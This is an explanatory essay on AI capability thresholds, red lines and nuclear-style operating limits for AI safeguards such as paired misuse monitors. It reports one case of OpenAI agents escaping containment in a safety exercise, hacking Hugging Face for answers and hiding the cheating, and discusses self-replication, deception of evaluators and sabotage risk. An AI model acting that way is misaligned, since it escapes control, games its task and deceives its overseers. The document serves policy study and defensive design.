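Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the general public as Claude Fable 5, adding extra safeguards without waiting for the higher threshold to be reached. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division between the models, with strong safeguards on Fable and an application process for organisations that want to use Mythos in biomedical research. The safeguards reduce the harm if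 the company has misjudged the threshold, but they also deny help to ordinary users with harmless questions.

### A trigger based on a simulated intrusion

Cyberattacks are easier to test, because a model can attempt a whole attack on a simulated network without hurting anyone. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a trigger based on the 32-step attack that they also used to get a success rate for their harm calculation. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing the full attack was distinguishable from zero. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

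| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

This trigger is much clearer than the companies' wording. An outside evaluator with access to the model could repeat the test, and nobody has to defend a particular success rate, such as 5%, as the point where danger begins. It would also have applied to both companies in the same way. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having reached its lower cyber threshold, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview. It has still limited direct access to later Mythos models to vetted users, but outsiders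 could not have predicted this from a threshold in its policy.

The statistics are weaker than they look, because ten attempts are very few. If a model has a true success rate of p, the chance that it fails every one of n independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, chance of failing ten attempts in a row. With a two-sided 95% confidence interval, zero successes in ten attempts are compatible with any true success rate up to about 31%. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%, but each model would have to fail 72 times in a row to support that figure by the same standard.

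The proposal's safeguard against reacting to one lucky run has no effect. Evaluators would calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is a range of true rates compatible with the observed result, and the trigger would fire only if the lower end of the range were above zero. But the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so a single completion would still fire the trigger. For one success in ten attempts, the range runs from about 0.25% to 44.5%.

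One genuine success proves that the model's success rate is above zero, because a model that cannot complete the attack will not complete it by luck. But it doesn't prove that the rate is high enough to matter. If evaluators required the lower end of the estimated range to exceed 5%, a model would need three successes in ten attempts to trigger the rule, and GPT-5.5 would not have triggered it.

Missing a dangerous model is the bigger risk. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, but only a 4% chance of failing all 30. A company that wanted to avoid triggering the threshold would therefore have an incentive to run the test as few times as possible. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, which prevents them from stopping early, but a common rule should also set a minimum well above ten.

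Small numbers of attempts also make it hard to rank models. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, a gap as large as two completions against six would appear about 17% of the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute had reported three completions in ten attempts for Mythos Preview before a later evaluation found six.

The computing budget is also part of the threshold. Models' success on the simulated attack rises steadily as the budget grows, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and no sign of levelling off. A fixed budget lets evaluators compare models fairly, but attackers can use more tokens. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens may succeed at a billion, so evaluators should also test some models well beyond the official budget.

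Two models completed the attack in April 2026, so this trigger can no longer show how close the most advanced models are to a more serious level. Anterola and colleagues propose further levels for finding security flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended targets. They consider the first of these already reached for open-source software, where one system of AI agents had found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities. They have no equally clear test for breaking into well-defended targets.

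### Two years of AI progress in one

In February 2026 Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at the point where AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which models' abilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of improvement.

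The difference matters because twice as much research work does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and become three times as efficient with it, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold a year. Two years of progress in one year would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. A model now has to make progress twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period the company has observed without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. Alternatively, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no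 more than five times their cost.

Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale, and a chip shortage would have cut this to 5. If AI systems doing research keep it at 10, they have doubled the pace of progress, but the scores would show an unchanged trend. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress might continue at the same rate, and the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That position is coherent, but if the shortage ended, progress could jump to 20 points a year with little warning.

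Nobody can directly observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The estimate puts this threshold in a grey zone too, because its range includes the policy's factor of two. It does not by itself show that the decision was wrong, because METR estimated the speed of research and development, while Anthropic's threshold concerns the resulting progress.

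Anterola and colleagues suggest a measure that outsiders could calculate. A model would reach their threshold if progress ran at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. They chose these figures to match both OpenAI's wording and Anthropic's. Doubling the pace for a year produces one extra year of progress, and so does multiplying it by five for three months, since (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1.

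An index that combines scores from many tests shows how quickly capabilities improved up to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's best model scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, between two models from 2024 and 2025, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times faster, well short of five times.

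The same figures leave less margin when compared with Anthropic's factor of two. At the old rate, scores would have risen 6 points in those 134 days, but they rose 16. The extra 10 points equal about 0.6 years of progress at the old rate, and a full extra year would match the threshold. This doesn't mean that Anthropic was 60% of the way to the threshold, because the comparison uses only a few models, the researchers read the scores off a chart, and more computing power may explain some of the gain.

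It is very hard to tell that a model will pass a threshold of this kind before it does. A company that waits to observe a doubled pace over a full year will have made two years of normal progress by then. A fivefold pace could be observed over three months, but those months would contain 15 months of progress at the old rate. The measure also lags because a new model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help. The people responsible for safeguards would learn that they had less time than they thought only after much of it had passed.

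Anthropic's wording does allow it to act on an acceleration it expects but has not yet observed, which could bring the decision forward. But such a forecast relies on judgement, and the company has found even simpler judgements difficult. Until February 2026, its policy included a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. That month, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

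The current policy no longer has a threshold for entry-level research. It has a separate one for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work, which requires a similar argument about safety. Anthropic notes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. The case for doing so is strong, because a developer can test whether a model completes a junior researcher's typical projects while senior staff still do the rest of the work, and would have some time left to prepare if the model could.

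## Red lines

A red line prohibits an outcome, behaviour or capability regardless of safeguards or benefits, so a developer whose model crosses one has to stop. If the model reaches a capability threshold instead, the developer can continue once it has added the required safeguards.

People often use "red line" more loosely. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) applies it to the points in company policies at which developers must pause and work out how to make a system safe. The pause ends once the company finds adequate safeguards, so these points work more like capability thresholds.

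### Uses, behaviour and capabilities

A red line can limit how people use a model, how the model behaves or what it is able to do. For example, a model that can break into a bank's computers crosses a red line on capability, even if it never attacks anyone. It crosses a red line on behaviour if it breaks in without being told to. If a criminal tells it to break in, the criminal crosses a red line on use.

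Red lines on use are the easiest to fit into existing law. Treaties already ban chemical weapons whatever tools people use to design them, so a government can enforce that ban without deciding which AI models are too dangerous. But by the time someone crosses the line, the model may have millions of users. A red line on capability applies much earlier, though it also forbids models that would have done only good, such as one that finds security flaws so that banks can fix them.

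It is hard to write red lines that cover every dangerous behaviour. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) criticises the usual practice of listing forbidden outputs case by case, because topic, wording and context can combine in unlimited ways. Developers then add new lines only after something has gone wrong. The paper proposes defining lines by the patterns of reasoning that lead to dangerous outputs. That would cover more cases, but reasoning is much harder for an inspector to check than outputs.

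### The main proposals

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, produced a statement in Beijing. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed it, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five lines:

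- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes building new systems that are at least about as capable.
- **Power seeking.** A system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting weapon development.** A system must not substantially improve anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
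- **Cyberattacks.** A system must not be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- **Deception.** A system must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit capabilities. The line on power seeking limits behaviour, and the one on weapons mainly limits use. The statement leaves open whether a model should be judged with its safeguards in place. If a filter reliably blocks questions about weapons, the finished product doesn't help anyone design one, although the model inside it could. If the weapons line applies to the model without the filter, it is a capability threshold.

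The Global Call for AI Red Lines was launched on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed it at its launch, according to the OECD, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives later totals of more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The call urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but leaves the choice of lines to them.

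By early December 2026 governments had announced no such agreement. IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. The next session is not until May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Even supporters of red lines have found it hard to settle on specific ones. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas that workshop participants raised, from loss of control to children's safety, and notes that not everyone supported its specific lines.

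Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese non-profit, sets a warning threshold, called a "yellow line", before each red line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) introduced the idea. Models above a yellow line need more rigorous tests than the basic ones required below it. The laboratory built the idea into a framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a model approaching a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight, and that crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This line is less strict than its name suggests, because crossing it does not necessarily lead to restrictions.

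The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put red lines into American criminal law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban both permanently. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department has staff and clear rules.

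The bill would also ban AI systems with "precursor" traits, which it defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

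### How the proposed lines hold up

Developers can use a red line only if they can tell when they are approaching it, and for it to be useful to their rivals, the rivals must be able to tell when someone has crossed it. It also matters whether existing models have already crossed it.

| Proposed line | Can a developer tell before training? | Can an outsider verify a crossing? | Have today's models crossed it? |
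|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing: replication or improvement | No | Copying, with access to the model; improvement, only with company records | Copying, very probably; improvement, disputed |
| Beijing: power seeking | No | Only by judging what is "undue" | Unclear |
| Beijing: weapons | No | Partly, through slow trials | Unclear |
| Beijing: cyberattacks | No | Largely, on simulated networks | Probably |
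| Beijing: deception | No | Hardly | Unknown |
| Global Call | No specific line to test | It asks for lines that outsiders can verify | No specific line to test |
| Shanghai: biology | No, but a yellow line may give warning | Partly, with written tests | None had in July 2025 |
| US bill: superintelligence | No | Only for tasks that evaluators can test safely | Probably not |
| US bill: automating AI research | No | Only with company records | Yes, by the sponsors' own account |
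| US bill: 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Largely, from chips and records | Yes, the leading ones |

Only the limit on computing power passes the first test. A company planning a training run knows how many chips it will use and for how long. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run will reach 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days. An inspector could check the plan against the company's records and its electricity use.

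Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable over time. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, then after two years a run just under a fixed limit will achieve what would have taken nine times as much computing power at the start. A government would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the permitted level of ability steady.

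Lines drawn at the final outcome have the opposite problem, because nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, and a developer who found out by accident would be too late to prevent it. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that the law must therefore forbid risky earlier states, as nuclear treaties ban concrete precursors. The American bill attempts this with its six traits. But nuclear precursors include physical materials that inspectors can weigh, while a phrase such as "could lead to" superintelligence might cover almost any improvement in a general-purpose model.

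A ban on possession might also lead some companies to avoid testing their models. A company may learn that its model has a forbidden trait only when it runs the test, and from then on it knowingly possesses an illegal system. According to Reason, the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which would give some protection against deliberate ignorance.

The Beijing statement deals with uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on developers, who must demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a line. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have them demonstrate this to their own governments. Any system in the grey zone is therefore forbidden. Anthropic responded to its doubts about Claude Opus 4 by adding safeguards. Under a red line with this burden of proof, it would have had to stop unless it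 could show that the safeguards were enough.

Deception is the hardest red line to verify, because an evaluator who finds no sign of it may be looking at an honest model or a very good deceiver. Even when misbehaviour is discovered, the wording may not settle whether a red line was crossed. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. The agents clearly attacked without permission, but it is open to argument whether they could have caused "serious financial losses", whether they increased their power "unduly", and whether they could mislead their designers "consistently". A rule that leaves this case undecided needs more work before anyone signs it.

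The ability to carry out serious cyberattacks probably exists already. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) notes that in August OpenAI could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework. A year earlier, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports Shanghai AI Laboratory's own tests, found no model above a red line in any area, and none above even the yellow line for cyberattacks. Nine months after those results, Claude Mythos Preview could complete a whole simulated attack.

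### A model that copies itself

Although a red line against autonomous replication sounds clear, the Beijing line, read literally, very probably rules out capable open-weight models that already exist. A model's weights are computer files, and an AI agent that can run commands on the machine that holds them can copy them in one step. If the weights are public, the agent can download them from a website. Renting a server and starting the copy is ordinary work for a modern coding agent.

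A system that copies itself is worrying if it can also pay for its own computing, hide from the people looking for it and make new copies faster than they can delete the old ones. A copy that people can switch off is not especially dangerous. A better line might therefore forbid any system that could keep itself running for a month while a competent team tried to shut it down. Evaluators could test parts of this on a closed network, such as whether the model can earn money or restore a deleted copy. They couldn't safely run the full test on the open internet, so they would have to infer the result from these partial tests, as they do for biological weapons.

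The answer would also depend on the company's security. A model behind a slow network connection may be unable to get its weights out, while the same model at a careless company could do so in an afternoon. A red line that covers "any AI system" may have to cover the system and its surroundings together.

### AI that improves AI

No clear moment marks the start of AI that improves AI. A programmer who uses a model to fix a typing error in training code is already getting some help from AI in building AI. At the other extreme, a model designs, trains and tests its successor while nobody at the company understands the work. Companies have moved steadily from the first situation toward the second. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports two disclosures from one week of September 2026, in which leading developers described AI doing a growing share of the work on its next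 version.

Sanders and Casar have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that their bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies use now. It cites a METR estimate from November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's role in research. It is debatable whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also bans the capacity to "automate" it, without any such qualifier. The sponsors want to stop this work, so they may intend to outlaw current systems. Anyone who wants a warning of a future danger would need to draw the line at a more advanced capability, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is difficult to measure.

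The Beijing wording differs in allowing improvement with human approval and assistance. Under this approach, a government could forbid any AI system to start a large training run, or to change another model's weights, until a named person has approved it. The company would know how to comply before training began, and an auditor could compare the approvals with the records of what ran. But this rule restricts what systems may do without limiting their abilities. It is also vulnerable to the drift that Rasmussen described. An engineer who receives 300 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the records.

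### The case for bright lines

A bright line is a limit so clear that people rarely disagree about whether someone has crossed it. Bright lines are useful mainly because competitors can coordinate on them. A company will hold back more readily if it can tell that its rivals are holding back too, and it is much easier to check that nobody trains models above a certain size than that everybody takes reasonable care. Experiments also suggest that groups cooperate better to avoid a disaster when they know exactly where its threshold is.

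Coordination has to be international to work fully. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* points out that if a country stops only its own companies, superintelligence may still be built abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. Governments could negotiate such a treaty more easily if it set a few limits that their inspectors could verify.

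Red lines are also harder to weaken gradually. With a capability threshold, a company can reconsider which safeguards are adequate before every release. If a filter that blocks 98% of attacks was good enough last time, 97% may seem good enough now. A red line makes the first exception obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling similarly argued that although a small nuclear weapon may do no more damage than a large conventional bomb, using no nuclear weapons is a more natural limit than using only small ones.

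This advantage depends on the line having a natural stopping place. "Greatly accelerate" has none, so people could erode it as easily as any other phrase. The American bill's definition of superintelligence changed before the bill reached Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued three weeks before introducing the bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. The version they introduced covers only systems that outperform humans on most tasks. The change may just be better drafting, since the earlier wording might have covered existing models, but it shows that a few words can change which systems are covered.

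### The case against, with replies

A precise line is useful even though its exact position is arbitrary. A model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ operations is no safer than one trained with slightly more, but developers still benefit from a clear threshold, as drivers do from a speed limit. It is harder to keep the threshold current, because a sensible number becomes a poor one within a few years. Somebody must have the power to change it, and companies will press for it to be raised. Requiring published reasons and an outside review for each change would make that pressure less effective.

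A line may also lead developers, even cautious ones, to go right up to it once they know where it is. A company that may not train models above a certain size has a strong reason to train just below it. A yellow line is a good remedy if crossing it has a consequence, such as having to wait for an outside review before continuing. Without a consequence, developers can ignore it. Shanghai AI Laboratory placed most of the models it tested in 2025 above the yellow line for persuasion, and its framework is only an example for other developers to adopt.

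The third danger is that someone crosses the line and nothing happens. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. A sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus the following year, and the United States did not carry out the air strikes it had prepared. Defenders of that decision argue that the threat still led Syria to surrender its declared stockpile. But sarin killed dozens more people there in 2017, and many governments came to take American warnings less seriously.

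AI red lines risk losing credibility from the day governments adopt them, because existing models may already have crossed several. Very harsh penalties don't solve this, since prosecutors might read the definition narrowly to avoid imprisoning a developer's staff for 20 years or closing the company. Before adopting a line, governments should test current models against it and decide what will happen to any that fail. If they are not prepared to stop those models, they should draw the line somewhere else or call it a capability threshold.

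## Operating limits in nuclear power plants as a model for AI limits

A developer may rightly decide that a model is safe to release with certain safeguards, but one of them may break a month later. Capability thresholds and red lines don't specify how long staff may keep the model running while they repair the safeguard. Nuclear plants have had rules for this kind of failure since at least the 1960s. The licence of every US plant includes technical specifications, which state the limits within which the reactor must run, the equipment that must work, and what operators must do, and by when, if something fails.

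### Four layers of limits

The US regulation 10 CFR 50.36 lists what the specifications must contain. Safety limits are the layer closest to the danger. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, they restrict important measurements, such as pressure, to protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. A reactor that exceeds a safety limit has to shut down, and its owner cannot restart it until the NRC agrees.

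The next limits are automatic protection settings, at which equipment acts automatically and early enough to correct a problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit. In the NRC's standard specifications for Babcock & Wilcox reactors, the safety limit for coolant pressure is typically 2,750 pounds per square inch. These reactors normally run at about 2,150 and shut down automatically at about 2,350. This leaves about 400 pounds per square inch for instrument errors and any further rise in pressure while the shutdown takes effect.

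Limiting conditions for operation form a layer further out. They set the minimum equipment and performance that a plant needs to keep running, so a plant can fail one while its pressure and temperature are perfectly normal. The regulation requires a limiting condition for anything that meets one of four criteria:

- instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the barrier around the coolant
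- any measurement or restriction that the accident calculations take as their starting point
- equipment that those calculations rely on to control an accident
- anything else that experience or risk analysis has shown to be important for public safety

Most limiting conditions require all the duplicate parts of a safety system to work. The NRC explains that this allows a plant to cope with an accident even if any single part fails. If one of two emergency pumps is broken, the plant can still handle an accident, but not if the second pump also fails.

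The outermost layer consists of surveillance requirements, which are scheduled tests and inspections. A standby pump that broke a month ago can look just like a working one until someone tries to start it. If the staff don't test a part on time, they generally have to treat it as broken. But they may exceed the scheduled interval between tests by up to a quarter. If they discover later that they missed a test, they get at least 24 hours to do it, provided they have good reason to expect the part to pass.

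### Where the numbers come from

Engineers derive the limits from the plant's safety analysis, a long report with calculations of how the plant would behave in a range of accidents. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* gives an example. If the analysis assumes a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications set the limit at 1,325. The reactor might be safe at 1,400, but nobody has shown this. The limit therefore marks the edge of what engineers have analysed, which ideally lies well inside the boundary of safe operation.

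The regulation also requires a summary of the reasons for each limit. The operators at Chernobyl never learned the main reason for their 15-rod limit.

One limiting condition in the Babcock & Wilcox specifications tests the analysis of the reactor core, so it can apply even when no equipment has failed. Engineers predict the core's reactivity, which is roughly how readily it sustains a chain reaction, and operators compare the prediction with measurements. If the two differ by more than 1%, the staff have seven days to re-evaluate the core design and the safety analysis and to set any needed restrictions. If they miss that deadline, they have to shut down the reactor within six hours.

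### Three days without a diesel generator

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need electricity even in an emergency. A typical plant has two connections to the grid and two diesel generators. Each generator can supply one of two duplicate sets of safety equipment and must start and connect within about ten seconds if the grid fails.

Suppose a senior operator declares one generator out of service at 8:00 on a Monday. The table combines the repair rules in the NRC's *AC Sources* (2001) with the usual shutdown deadlines.

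| Time | What the staff must have done |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8:00 | Shown that the other generator does not have the same fault, or tested it |
| Thursday, 8:00 | Repaired the broken generator |
| Thursday, 14:00 | If they have not repaired it, stopped the chain reaction |
| Friday, 20:00 | If they still have not repaired it, cooled the reactor to 200°F or below |

They also have to check the grid connections more often than usual. The NRC gives three reasons for allowing 72 hours: the remaining sources can supply enough power, the staff need a reasonable time for repairs, and an accident is unlikely in such a short period.

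Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years and the remaining generator fails to start one time in 50. The chance of losing both during a three-day repair is about one in 120,000. If the plant ran for a whole year with one generator, the chance would be one in 1,000. The deadline reduces the risk by limiting how long the plant depends on a single generator, even though it doesn't make failures rarer.

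The deadline gets shorter if something else breaks. Suppose an emergency pump supplied by the working generator fails on Tuesday. Its twin still runs on grid power but would stop if the grid failed. After four hours, the staff have to count the twin as broken too, which normally triggers a much stricter deadline. This rule addresses the problem Rasmussen saw at Zeebrugge, where nobody tracked the combined effect of separate departments' decisions on the same safety margin.

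The time limit usually starts only when a senior operator on shift decides that the plant does not meet the condition. A reluctant operator can delay that decision, and no time limit applies to a fault that nobody has found.

### The general shutdown rule and its exceptions

Nobody can list every combination of failures in advance, so the standard specifications include a general shutdown rule. It applies when operators cannot carry out the listed actions or when no listed action covers the situation. The operators have one hour to begin shutting down the plant. They must stop the chain reaction within seven hours and reach a cold shutdown within 37 hours.

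Nuclear plant operators have to start shutting down when the specifications don't cover a situation, whereas people in many organisations would carry on. For example, if the specifications cover one broken pump and a second one fails, the operators start shutting down without having to argue about whether the plant is still safe. They may halt the shutdown if they repair a pump in time.

Regulators grant exceptions, partly because shutting down disturbs the reactor and carries some risk. An owner can apply for a permanent change to its licence. If a plant is about to break a single requirement, the NRC can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, according to *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a critical account of the agency.

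Some plants can also calculate a longer repair deadline from a model of their own risks. The deadline cannot exceed 30 days, and staff have to recalculate it whenever other relevant equipment changes. They may not use this method to voluntarily take every copy of a required system out of service. The method replaces a standard deadline with one that fits the plant's condition, but the new deadline is only as reliable as the risk model.

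### The leak at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor when the nozzle tipped to one side. They found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside it. The cooling water contains boric acid, and water leaking from the crack had corroded through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the coolant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative arm of the US Congress, notes that the lining had begun to bulge and showed evidence of cracking. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

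The plant was allowed to leak no more than one gallon of coolant per minute from unidentified sources. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that the rate had rarely exceeded a fifth of that limit. The monthly average peaked at 0.8 gallons per minute in 1998–99, mainly because of a temporary change to some relief valve pipes. From May 1999 until February 2002, it stayed between 0.1 and 0.3.

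But the amount of water lost was a poor guide to corrosion, which depended on where the acid collected. Tests had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle could eat away about four inches of steel a year, even if the leak was too small for the plant's instruments to measure. At that rate, the acid could get through the lid in about 20 months without the leak coming near the plant's limit.

The specifications also set a stricter limit, which banned any leak through the metal of the reactor or its pipes and required an immediate shutdown if the staff identified one. That would have been the right limit, but the instruments could not distinguish such a leak from a dripping valve. The plant therefore broke its own specifications, probably for years, without anyone declaring a violation.

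There were other signs. The acid clogged the building's air coolers so badly that workers cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the leak-detecting radiation monitors had once lasted a month but now sometimes needed changing every day. In 1999 the filters began to collect rust, and a laboratory concluded that it probably came from a very small steam leak.

The company dealt mainly with the effects of the leak. It installed extra air filters, moved the points where the monitors drew in air, and asked the NRC to relax the specifications. Until then, the plant had to shut down within six hours if both sets of radiation monitors were out of service at once, which had happened at least twice. The NRC agreed to remove this requirement in November 1999. Each exception may have looked reasonable on its own, but this one made it easier to keep the plant running even though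 the clogged monitors were a sign that something was wrong.

The plant faced the pressures Rasmussen described. Between 1991 and 2001 its engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation, and the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, inspectors filmed what they called "mountains" of acid deposits on the lid. Workers removed the cleaning equipment after one day, as scheduled, and left some of the deposits behind.

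NRC inspectors at the site knew about many of these signs, but the agency regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and never connected them. Leakage had increased about tenfold in the last four months of 1998, and no rule required anyone to explain the rise. The NRC's task force later recommended that the agency respond to rising leakage even when a plant is within its limit.

### How the inspection came to be delayed

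In the spring of 2001, inspectors found serious cracks in similar nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. That August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut the reactor down for refuelling.

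The NRC drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December, but never issued it. After months of discussion, the two sides settled on mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant and had instead used its guidance on licence changes. The agency's estimate of the risk was flawed and too low, but even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC replied that its guidance was sufficient.

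The compromise extended the danger by less than seven weeks and did not cause the cavity, most of which had probably already formed. But it shows why agreeing on the response in advance matters. A broken diesel generator would have closed the plant within days, without a negotiation. No deadline covered a suspected crack in the reactor's lid, so the company could argue for more time and the regulator had to decide whether it had enough evidence to refuse. The plant stayed closed for two years after the cavity was discovered.

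### An illustrative operating limit for a misuse monitor

An AI developer could write a limiting condition in the same form. The example below is an illustration, and no company or regulator has adopted it.

Suppose a developer relies on two independent monitors to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The limiting condition is that both monitors must screen every conversation whenever the public can use the model. Each must also have blocked at least 95% of a set of test attacks within the past 24 hours.

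| Condition | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor fails or misses its daily test | Test the other monitor and check it for the same fault | 1 hour |
| One monitor fails or misses its daily test | Restore it | 24 hours |
| The staff miss either deadline | Block all biology questions, except from vetted customers | 1 more hour |
| Both monitors fail | Block all biology questions automatically, using a separate topic filter | Immediately |
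| The topic filter fails as well, or no listed condition fits | Suspend public access | 1 hour |

A named duty officer who does not report to the sales team would start the clock, and the company could not launch a new model while either monitor was down.

The deadlines should come from an analysis, as they do in a nuclear plant. Suppose people send 20 dangerous requests a day and each of two monitors misses 5% of them. If the monitors fail independently, both miss the same request 0.25% of the time, so one request gets through every 20 days. With only one monitor working, one gets through every day, so as many get through during a 24-hour repair as in 20 normal days. With no monitors, 20 would get through in a day, more than in a normal year.

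This calculation is optimistic in two ways. Monitors trained on similar data probably miss many of the same attacks. Attackers can also respond to a failure, whereas a broken diesel generator doesn't make a storm more likely to bring down the grid. If attackers noticed the failure and sent ten times as many requests, a one-day repair would be as bad as 200 normal days. Repair deadlines for AI may therefore need to be much shorter than those for nuclear plants, and the company should announce a failure only after repairing it.

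### Which parts of the nuclear system AI could copy

Nuclear operating limits are based on reactor designs that change slowly. The same standard specifications can serve a whole family of reactors for decades, while a frontier developer may replace its best model within months and give the current one new tools in the meantime. A developer could write each set of limits for one version of a model and its safeguards, and repeat the analysis before any major change. This would take time, but it is technically possible.

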